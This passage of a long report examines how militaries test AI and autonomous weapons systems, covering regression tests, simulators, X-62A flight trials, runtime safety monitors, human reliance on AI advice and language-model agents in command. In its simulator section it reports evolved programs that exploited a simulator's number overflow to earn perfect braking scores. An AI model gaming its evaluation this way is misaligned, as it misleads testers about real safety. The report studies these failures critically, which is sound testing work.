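Regression testing means repeating earlier tests on a new version to check that the update did not break anything. Comparing only total scores can miss such failures. Suppose the old model finds 950 of 1,000 vehicles and the new one finds 960. The new model may have found 40 that the old one missed but missed 30 that the old one found. If those 30 are mostly missile launchers, the army may prefer the old version. The overall gain is also weak evidence of progress, because if the two models were equally good, the 70 vehicles that only one model found would split at least this unevenly more than a quarter of the time.

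The 2024 manual requires test plans to state when, how and how often developers train the models, and which regression tests must follow. Testers must also relate changes in performance to earlier results and automate as much of the work as they can. According to the guidebook, a deliberate change to a fielded model may require revalidating both the model and its data.

How much time testers have depends on the system. The Defense Science Board gives three examples:

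- A program that recognises major combat vehicles may seldom need updating, because the vehicles and sensors change slowly. Human testers can check each new version, and the Board considers existing methods generally adequate.
- A system that suppresses roadside bombs may need a new version within days or hours as the enemy adapts. Automated tests do most of the work, and a human tester reviews the overall results.
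- An electronic warfare system may have to adapt faster than people can react. Testers check limits on its inputs and outputs beforehand. They can collect trials of those limits, which stay fixed, even though the rest of the system keeps changing.

GAO found in December 2025 that the department's rules for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked leading practices such as iterative testing, in which testers repeat and extend their tests as the design develops. As of March 2026, the department planned to revise its testing policy by the end of 2026, and the Army and Navy planned to revise theirs by the end of 2027.

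Repeated submissions inflate pass-or-fail results just as they inflate test scores. If a contractor submits ten versions of a drone, each with 90% reliability, the chance that at least one passes the 29-trial test is 38%. The test report should therefore include the failed attempts.

### How much old evidence counts

Restarting the trials from zero after every small update would be very expensive and would waste evidence that is probably still relevant. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that using data from earlier versions of a machine learning model to support a reliability claim is likely to be infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough. Retraining can change all of a model's internal numbers at once, whereas a programmer who changes one line of ordinary code can often show which functions it affects.

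Some researchers take a middle position. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that assume a change was an improvement and use safe operation before it to argue for safety after it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object to the "all-or-nothing" habit of reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. They give an example in which the conditions change but the system does not.

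In one example, a self-driving vehicle has operated in a city in autumn and winter and will now do so in spring and summer, when adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of all scenarios. The assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle is no more likely to fail in the new season. Before counting any trials, the assessor is also 80% confident that it fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000 in either season. The assessor wants to show that it fails in no more than one scenario in 1,000 in the new season. Conservative Bayesian inference gives the lowest confidence in that claim that could result from any starting belief consistent with these assumptions.

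After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new season, that confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises it to 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that those 1,000 old scenarios can replace about 120 new ones. Further old scenarios add less and less, because the starting beliefs limit how high the confidence can go.

This is a sensible way to count old evidence in part, but most of the confidence comes from the initial 80%. Under the zero-failure formula, which uses no starting belief, 200 trials give only 18% confidence in the same claim, though the two kinds of confidence aren't strictly comparable. It is also risky to assume that the new conditions are no worse for a trained model, because conditions that seem easier to a human driver, such as summer, may be harder for the model. Maven's models lost much of their accuracy when they moved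 from deserts to the green landscape of the Philippines.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. To apply their method to a retrained model, an assessor would have to defend the claim that the new version is no worse than the old one. It would help if a regression test showed that the new version missed very few targets the old one had found, especially if the test used new images as well as the old ones. Another option is staged deployment, which starts with a small, closely supervised release to limit harm. Each period without failures then helps justify a wider release. This works best if the developers don't change the model during a stage.

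## Simulators, test ranges and flight tests

Testers can score the drone's vehicle detector on stored pictures because its output for one picture does not affect what the next picture shows. But a vehicle that steers itself changes what its sensors record with every turn, so testers need a test environment that responds to its movements. They usually start with simulated surroundings and replace them with real ones in stages.

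### From software to soldiers

The table shows the test stages for a hypothetical uncrewed jet that has to fly and fight by itself. Programmes differ in the details, and some skip a stage.

| Stage | What goes in | What testers measure | What lets the jet move on | What the stage cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The jet's software, with a simulated jet, weather and enemy | Crashes, broken rules and wins over thousands of runs | It reaches its pass marks in every planned condition | Effects that the simulator's builders left out |
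| Simulation with real hardware | The same software on the jet's own computer, with artificial sensor signals | Delays, lost messages, reactions to unplugged parts | Decisions arrive in time and faults lead to a safe state | Vibration, airflow and real sensor data |
| Mixed live and simulated exercise | A real jet in the air, with simulated enemies and weapons | The gap between the flight and the simulator's prediction | The gap is small, or engineers can explain it | Whether the jet's sensors would find a real enemy |
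| Range trial | Real jets and real opponents in closed airspace | Distances, times, hits and interventions by safety staff | No unexplained behaviour near the limits | An enemy who ignores the range's safety rules |
| Trial with military users | Production-like jets, an ordinary unit and a realistic mission | Mission success, repairs, workload | Officials accept the evidence | Very rare failures |

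The great advantage of software simulation is the number of tests it can run. If a dogfight lasts five minutes, 1,000 copies of a simulator running at ten times normal speed can produce 120,000 dogfights an hour. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to run the exact software that the vehicle will carry. Some of that software may work properly only at normal speed, which would cut the total to 12,000 an hour.

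Tests with real hardware, which the department calls bench testing, check whether the system makes decisions quickly enough. Two jets closing at 1,200 miles an hour cover 176 feet in a tenth of a second, so a delay that is harmless in a slow drone could cause a collision between jets.

Mixed exercises combine live elements (real equipment), virtual elements (real people operating simulators) and constructive elements (people and equipment both simulated by a computer). A single real jet can then face 20 simulated enemies, or one on a collision course, without danger to anyone. But the enemies exist only as data, so the jet's radar has nothing to detect.

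Testers can also fly the software in a substitute aircraft before they risk the intended one. The Department of Defense describes a progression from foam hobby aircraft through small drones to converted fighters. Mistakes cost less with the cheaper aircraft, but these may be too small to carry the full computer, and tests on them can miss faults that arise only when all the parts of the real system work together.

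### Checking the simulator

Engineers also have to test the simulator itself. They fly a manoeuvre in the real jet, record the commands and the weather, feed both into the simulator and compare the simulated path with the real one. Then they let the software fly the real and simulated jets separately. This is a harder check, because a small error in the simulated jet's position can lead the software to a different decision, after which the two flights differ widely.

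The Department of Defense advises testers to compare the variation between runs as well as the average. Suppose a jet takes 14.2 seconds on average to complete a turn in flight, with a standard deviation of 0.9 seconds, and 14.0 seconds in the simulator, with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. The averages are close, but if a turn of more than 15.5 seconds would take the jet into closed airspace, and the times are normally distributed, this would happen on about 7% of real turns and almost never in the simulator.

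A good match between simulated and real results also covers only what the engineers compared. A simulator that predicts turns accurately may still produce radar echoes with far too little noise.

Software that learns by trial and error can also exploit simulator flaws that no human pilot would think of. In the 1990s the Swedish software researcher Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to produce programs that braked landing aircraft with a cable. Gentle braking scored highly. Some of the programs instead pulled so hard that the force was too large for the computer to store. The simulator recorded it as zero and gave the programs perfect scores for braking that would have wrecked a real aircraft.

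If developers train software in a simulator and testers score it in the same one, any simulator flaw that the software exploits raises its score in both training and testing. The problem is similar to leakage between training and test images. The Department of Defense recommends independent, government-owned simulators, which help if their builders did not copy the original simulator's errors. Testers should also look closely at the best runs, since an impossibly good result is often the first sign of a flaw.

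### The X-62A

The best-known public case is the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA used it in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that began in 2019 and used dogfighting as its test problem. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the screening, in which AI programs flew simulated F-16s against one another in August 2020 and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

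In December 2022 software from four organisations flew the real jet at Edwards Air Force Base in California, with simulated opponents and weapons. DARPA had planned to use smaller aircraft first, but skipped that phase and saved a year or more. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulations, which he called normal when moving to real flight. DARPA's announcement does not describe the differences, although they would be among the most useful results for other testers.

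The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In September 2023, the software flew against a crewed F-16. Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in just over a second.

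Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI independently of it, but never had to during the dogfights. The jet also had automatic safety trips, which an official working with the Air Force Research Laboratory considered the key to fast testing. Developers could change the software after a flight and fly it again within hours, without creating a new safety problem.

Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines a flight. The flights are good evidence that a team can test learned software safely in a fighter and that the software can fly a dogfight, but because the software kept changing, they are weak evidence of its reliability. Even 21 faultless flights of one unchanged version would support a claim of only about 87% reliability at 95% confidence. Kohler also gives no win rate for the dogfights.

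The conditions were also easier than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors, face uncooperative opponents or fly missions other than air combat. Later work addresses some of these gaps. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing of autonomy* reports that an upgrade will let the jet test AI together with combat systems and other aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* adds that researchers will be able to feed the software data from several types of sensor, including an infrared one that finds and tracks aircraft. In its follow-on programme, AIR, DARPA plans to study several aircraft fighting together with incomplete information.

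### Letting a simpler component take over

The X-62A's safety trips are a form of runtime assurance, in which a simple component monitors the vehicle while it operates and takes control if the complicated software is about to cross a limit. Some F-16s already carry such a system for human pilots. When it predicts that the jet will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a version that takes over gradually. A computer predicts the path the jet would follow if it began a level 180-degree turn immediately, and finds *h*, the smallest safety margin along that path. It then blends the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

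command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. At the limit, λ reaches 1 and the backup turn takes over. The constant β determines how early control shifts to the backup. With a hypothetical β of 0.01 per foot, the backup would have 5% of the control with 300 feet to spare and 50% with 70 feet.

The team tried this on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot in place of an AI. Over five flights and 14 planned tests, the pilot repeatedly tried to break limits on height, position and g-force, the load that a hard turn puts on the jet and its crew. The system kept the jet above its minimum height and out of the forbidden airspace. However, the jet bobbed up and down near the height limits while the pilot kept pushing, and the system began to intervene well above the minimum height.

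With runtime assurance, testers need to show that the monitor detects danger in time, that the backup manoeuvre works from wherever the learned software might leave the jet, and that the handover is safe. They no longer need to show that the software will never fly the jet into the ground, which might take thousands of flights for every version. The monitor, backup manoeuvre and handover stay the same when developers retrain the software, so evidence about them stays valid for longer. Testers can also trigger interventions deliberately, several times in one flight, instead of waiting for the software to make a mistake.

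Suppose the software heads for a limit on one flight in ten, and the backup fails in one intervention in 1,000. The jet then breaks the limit on about one flight in 10,000. That estimate is too low if the software tends to need the backup in the positions from which recovery is hardest, such as a steep dive at low speed. Testers therefore have to start interventions from positions the software reaches, as well as from positions a test pilot would choose.

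They also have to count unnecessary interventions. A monitor that pulls the jet out of every dogfight would make it very safe and useless.

The method works best for limits that instruments can measure, such as height, speed or the edge of a no-strike zone. It does much less to prevent an attack on the wrong vehicle, because a monitor that could recognise an ambulance would need its own vision model, which would pose the same testing problem. Even for measurable limits, the Department of Defense warns that the boundary is difficult to define when many quantities interact, and that the monitor also needs verification.

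### What a proof covers

Because a monitor and its backup are fairly simple, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that they work. In model checking, a program examines every state that a simplified description of the system can reach. In theorem proving, engineers use software to prove that the design meets its specification. Both methods can cover cases that no test would include.

The g-force limit on the X-62A shows what such a proof depends on. Singletary and colleagues assumed that the load *N* moves towards the commanded load *u* at a rate proportional to the gap between them:

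d*N*/d*t* = (*u* − *N*)/τ

The constant τ describes how slowly the jet responds. For a constant command and a starting load *N*₀, the solution is *N* = *u* + (*N*₀ − *u*)e^(−*t*/τ). The load approaches the commanded value but never passes it. If the load starts below 4 g and the computer never commands more than 4 g, the jet can't exceed 4 g.

In some of the flight tests, the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The mathematics was right, but the jet's control system responds in a more complicated way than the equation describes. Singletary and colleagues counted all 14 tests as successes. That is fair for a first trial with such small excesses, but a strict pass mark on measured load would have failed some of them. They suggest adding a safety margin or using a better equation. A margin would be simpler but would also prevent some turns that the jet could make safely.

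The equations for the jet's motion also left out wind and treated the jet as a single point. Even with a proof, engineers still need flight tests, but the purpose becomes checking whether omissions like these matter. A proof also shows only that a system meets its specification, which may be inadequate. Engineers could have proved that the Mark 14 torpedo met the Navy's standard for success, and it would still have run too deep.

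Proofs become very expensive for large systems and are poorly suited to complicated interactions with the physical world. The Department of Defense recommends using them alongside test results in an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is fit for a stated use.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The US Air Force is testing collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed that October, and the company stressed that the flight was semi-autonomous, according to Losey (2025) in *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*.

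On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president, David Alexander, says this new autopilot had made about 43 flights, compared with nearly 700,000 for the standard autopilot, which the company had built for aircraft that do not manoeuvre hard. A fault that appears on one flight in 50 has a 42% chance of not appearing in 43 flights.

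The autopilot also contained the limits that protect the aircraft from dangerous commands. The crash is therefore a warning for runtime assurance, because a component meant to keep a vehicle safe can also bring it down. A simulator might not have revealed the fault, since it could have used the same wrong weight as the autopilot.

Test flights resumed in May after a software change. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, told Breaking Defense, in *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, that the response to the crash "validates our approach" of accepting risk in testing rather than in operations. That approach is sensible for an uncrewed aircraft, because a crash on a test range does less harm than the same crash in a war. But the response to the crash is weak evidence for it, since a year without crashes would presumably have been taken as validation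 too. Stronger evidence would be later tests finding fewer serious faults even as they get harder.

The tests have become harder. An experimental operations unit was already using the YFQ-44A in an exercise in the week of the pause. In September, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported plans to fly the drones with crewed aircraft in an exercise called Emerald Flag. The Air Force then demonstrated control of a YFQ-44A from an F-22 in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that software from Shield AI had flown several of the drones together and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI was one of the four organisations whose software flew the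 X-62A in 2022. By early December, a YFQ-42 had launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*).

A first success, like a readiness level, does not show how often a system will work. That will soon matter because the Air Force intends to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*).

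### How far simulation can replace flying

US law does not allow operational testing to rely on computer models alone, so the practical dispute is over how much of the evidence may come from simulators. The case for a larger share is strong. Flights are slow and expensive, and *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* argues that the delays may get worse as the software takes on real sensors and uncooperative opponents. Some tests are too dangerous to fly, and others would reveal secret tactics to anyone watching the range. No air force can fly the thousands of trials needed to support a claim of 99.9% reliability.

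The Department of Defense nevertheless regards simulation as a complement to live tests, not a replacement, and warns against relying on it too much. The official working with the Air Force Research Laboratory called it "critical" to fly the X-62A's software after training it in simulators, to find out how simulated and real flight differ. The Javelin's faulty wiring harness, an older case, also supports live testing, because nobody would have programmed the fault into a simulator.

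A simulator deserves more trust when it predicts results between conditions that engineers have checked in the air than when it predicts results beyond them. If it predicts a jet's turns accurately at 10,000 and 20,000 feet, it will probably do so at 15,000, and flying hundreds of turns there would waste money. Its predictions deserve much less trust for the first flight with a new autopilot, a new sensor or an enemy who behaves in a new way. The dispute over missile accuracy centered on the same distinction.

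Simulations and live tests can also make each other more useful. The Department of Defense suggests using simulations to choose the live tests that would teach testers the most. That might mean flying where two simulators disagree, or where a small error in the model would change the result from a hit to a crash. Programme managers under pressure to show progress will be tempted to fly where they expect to succeed, but those flights do the least to check the simulator.

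Neither method will find every failure before the aircraft enter service. The department expects autonomous systems to need further testing after acceptance, with monitoring and mock attacks, because many of the worst failures are very rare. Testers can then use records from units in the field to correct the simulator, if those units log what the software did and the contractor lets the government see the logs.

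## Testing operators and machines together

A safety monitor can keep a jet above a minimum height, but it cannot tell an ambulance from an army truck. Armed forces usually leave that judgment to a person who checks the AI's recommendations, so testers have to measure how accurate the person and the AI are together. A team can do worse than either would alone.

### When a good aid makes a worse team

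Suppose drone operators working alone correctly label 80 of 100 vehicles as friendly or enemy, and an AI aid correctly labels 90. If their errors are independent, both label 72 vehicles correctly and both label two incorrectly. They disagree on the other 26, where the aid is right 18 times and the operators eight times. The team's accuracy depends on which label the operators choose in those 26 cases.

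| What operators do when they disagree with the aid | Right advice accepted, of 18 | Wrong advice accepted, of 8 | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow it | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Follow it half the time, at random | 9 | 4 | 85% |
| Always follow it | 18 | 8 | 90% |
| Follow it mostly when it is right | 15 | 2 | 93% |
| Follow it mostly when it is wrong | 3 | 6 | 77% |

The last row can happen if the aid is badly calibrated and shows high confidence in its mistakes but low confidence in its correct answers. An aid without this fault can also do harm. Operators who are 95% accurate alone would be only 90% accurate if they always followed the aid.

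Testers measure over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept, and under-reliance as the share of right recommendations that they reject. In the last row, operators accept 75% of the wrong recommendations and reject 83% of the right ones, so telling them to trust the aid more, or less, would fix one problem and worsen the other. Testers should record each operator's answer before the recommendation appears. Otherwise they cannot tell an operator who followed the aid from one who already agreed with it.

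Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated systems, can lead people to favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can be just as harmful. In DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

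Testers also need to measure response time, workload and recovery from surprise. For response time, the share of decisions made in time is more useful than the median. If a crew has one minute to decide, a median of 20 seconds doesn't show that one decision in ten takes 90 seconds. Workload matters because an operator who checks alarms carefully in the first hour may accept them without checking in the sixth. To measure recovery from surprise, testers can introduce a fault without warning, such as a frozen video feed, and record how many operators notice, how long they take and whether they can continue the mission.

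### Controlled experiments

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how much 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, relied on advice when identifying aircraft. After five practice rounds, each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave advice, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether they presented the teammate as an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the teammate as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

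Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested made a difference mainly to people who already trusted AI. A changed answer may have been a correction, so these figures measure reliance in general, not over-reliance.

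In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When its advice was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

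The figures for under-reliance are less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. For the cadets, that is 229 rejections out of roughly 260 pieces of correct advice, or nearly nine in ten. Since the cadets had identified 77% of the practice pictures correctly, most of the responses counted as rejections probably came from cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

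The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is encouraging, but it may not come from their training. They took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. They were also much better at the task, although the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-judged trust, but in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

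The AI in both experiments was wrong about half the time, which no army would accept in a real aid. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. An operator whose aid has been right 500 times in a row may check the next answer less carefully than a cadet who sees ten pictures. The experiments did not cover errors of omission, in which a user misses something because the aid raised no alarm.

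### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy fighter in April, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot wrongly tracked another US fighter, which bombed the Patriot's radar. The system also appears to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

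The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot operators see the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains, so the crew saw a missile coming towards them. The system also sends coded signals that prompt aircraft to identify themselves. The Tornado did not respond, probably because its identification equipment had lost power without its crew knowing. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

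Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the crew had followed their rules for self-defence and that no single cause was to blame. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the British inquiry identified the computer's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the crew's training as key factors. A US Defense Science Board panel concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The panel also blamed poor identification equipment and the lack of a way to combine data from different sensors. The Defense Science Board (2005) noted that the nine missile engagements took place amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. With so few missiles among so many friendly aircraft, even a low rate of misclassification could produce many false alarms.

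Earlier exercises and tests in the region had already revealed part of the problem, showing that the share of aircraft positively identified "remains too low", according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Board called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

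But the share of aircraft identified does not show what a crew will do when the computer is wrong. An earlier test could have measured this by flying friendly aircraft towards a battery with the aircraft's identification equipment off, and adding simulated missiles so that a crew that never fired would also fail. Testers could then have recorded how often the crew held fire when the computer labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, how long they took to decide and what other information they used. Under the zero-failure rule, 29 correct decisions in 29 independent cases would support a claim that crews catch at least 90% of such errors. The false labels would have to be rare and unannounced, because a crew expecting them would be unusually careful.

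### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has studied a slower kind of decision in its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each round, software teams, most of them from companies, spend about two weeks building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The table combines official accounts of the 2025 rounds with officers' remarks to the press.

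| Round | Participants and task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | US and Canadian battle managers; finding possible actions against a target or other object | Decisions seven times as fast with the tools | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH 2 | Battle management crews; matching weapons to targets | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | "On par" officially; a general said some plans were not viable |
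| DASH 3 | US, Canadian and British operators; planning courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% usable from the best tool, 48% from people |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first round, in which battle managers worked through a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. This design rightly measures operators and tools together, but because everyone used the tools second, some of the gain could have come from practice. Having half the crews start with the tools would have separated the two effects.

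Accounts of the second round differ. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the machines generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams and were about as accurate. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, gave the ratio of ten plans to three and warned that not all of the machine's plans would work. His example was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. Breaking Defense noted that subtle errors like this take more expertise to catch. Both accounts could be true if people made mistakes as often as the machines and the 30-fold figure covers a longer period. But neither gives the share of human plans that were valid, so the public cannot check.

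Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that, in the third round, 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", against 48% of the human ones. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, cautioned in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. He also said that the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could use them, and that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

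The 97% is also the result for the best of several tools, and it measures the machine's plans before anyone reviewed them. If errors were independent, about a quarter of ten-plan batches would contain at least one bad plan, and the figure does not show how often operators would spot it. It also does not show that the tools had overcome the problem with clouds, because the simulation did not fully include weather and staff had to add its effects by hand.

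It is also unclear what "usable" meant, because the official accounts omit the scoring rules, who judged the plans, and whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes an older experiment that handled this better. Nine US officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans from software and from human staff on a scale of 0 to 10, with both sets presented in the same visual format. The grades were nearly the same, although the software took about 20 minutes per plan and the staff about 16 person-hours. Even this method shows only what experienced officers think of a plan. Testers would have to play the plans out against an opponent to see whether they work.

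In a later round, a Space Force officer led the crew, and software measured how the crew carried out each step, with and without the companies' tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for accuracy or speed.

### What the US manual requires

Under the Department of Defense's 2024 manual, DoDM 5000.101, a programme's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating the human-machine team. Operational testers must examine:

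- the tasks of the whole system, including its user, and what might prevent it from achieving its goals
- how easy the system is to use
- how often it does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does unintended ones, how fast it responds and how much work it can handle
- how well users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves its expected operating conditions
- whether there is confidence between user and system, and whether users can interpret its decisions
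- whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission
- the instructions and support that users receive
- the effectiveness and suitability of the team

This is a good list, and the requirement about unexpected behaviour addresses the Patriot crew's problem. But the manual sets no pass marks for these items and does not require testers to measure how often users accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Confidence is a poor substitute for those measurements, since a crew that completely trusts a bad system would score well on it. The department's developmental guidebook uses the better term "calibrated trust" and recommends testing it early to avoid costly rework. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that testers and operators keep revising the metrics together, because technical scores may not match performance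 in operations.

### Whether a human reviewer counts as a safeguard

Officials often answer concerns about AI errors by pointing to the person who approves each recommendation. General Claude said after DASH 2 that a human would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future". Human review can help because a reviewer may have information that the model lacks, such as that a road is full of refugees, but its value depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 30 are bad, a reviewer who catches 90% of the bad ones approves three of them, while one who catches 20% approves 24.

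As with the steps in the drone unit's mission, testers cannot simply multiply the model's error rate by the reviewer's. The reviewer may tend to miss the same cases as the model, or have no source of information besides the model. The Patriot crew could reject the computer's classification, but little on their screen gave them a reason to.

Time also limits human review. US Central Command reportedly generated roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. A single review team working around the clock would have had about 86 seconds for each target, and ten teams dividing the targets would have had about 14 minutes. A test that gives reviewers half an hour per target would be a poor measure of their performance in either case.

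Better design can reduce misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti's 2025 review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, as evidence that the most effective designs push users to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An interface could have operators give their own judgment before seeing the AI's, as the aircraft experiments did, though this would lose some of the speed the army bought the system for.

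Some people defend human review because it makes somebody responsible for each decision. That may justify keeping a reviewer who catches few errors, but accountability does not make the system more accurate. Testers can measure how much reviewers improve accuracy by planting known errors among ordinary recommendations, at a realistic pace and late in a shift, and counting the errors that reviewers catch and the good recommendations they reject. Until testers have done this, they should assume in any safety estimate that the reviewer catches nothing.

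## Language models and agents in military planning and command

Planting known errors works well when each recommendation is short and has a right answer, such as whether an aircraft is friendly. A language model may instead give a staff officer a six-page supply plan that could be wrong in dozens of places, and more than one plan could be acceptable. An agent may take 50 steps before it produces anything, and the officer may never see most of them.

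### Current uses and promised tests

In December 2025 the US Defense Department announced GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial language models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the portal opened with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models on 31 August 2026. The department expects staff to use ChatGPT for unclassified documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration. All three products have cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorisation for handling sensitive unclassified data, but this authorisation concerns data security and does not measure the accuracy of their answers.

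Some commands build their own tools. Technical experts prototyped dozens of apps alongside US Transportation Command's operators during the Iran war, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. An Army Cyber Command task force has "mapped out" a cyber protection team made up of AI agents, including network analysts, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

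The most ambitious public programme is Agent Network, which the Department of War announced in June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The programme builds on the command software behind the Maven Smart System. CDAO, which leads the work, describes its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The department says that the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But the agents still limit those decisions, because commanders cannot choose a good option that the agents left out.

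The announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It gives no metrics or pass marks, and the department's 2024 manual on operational testing, which excludes generative AI, does not supply them. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

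### How testers score a language model

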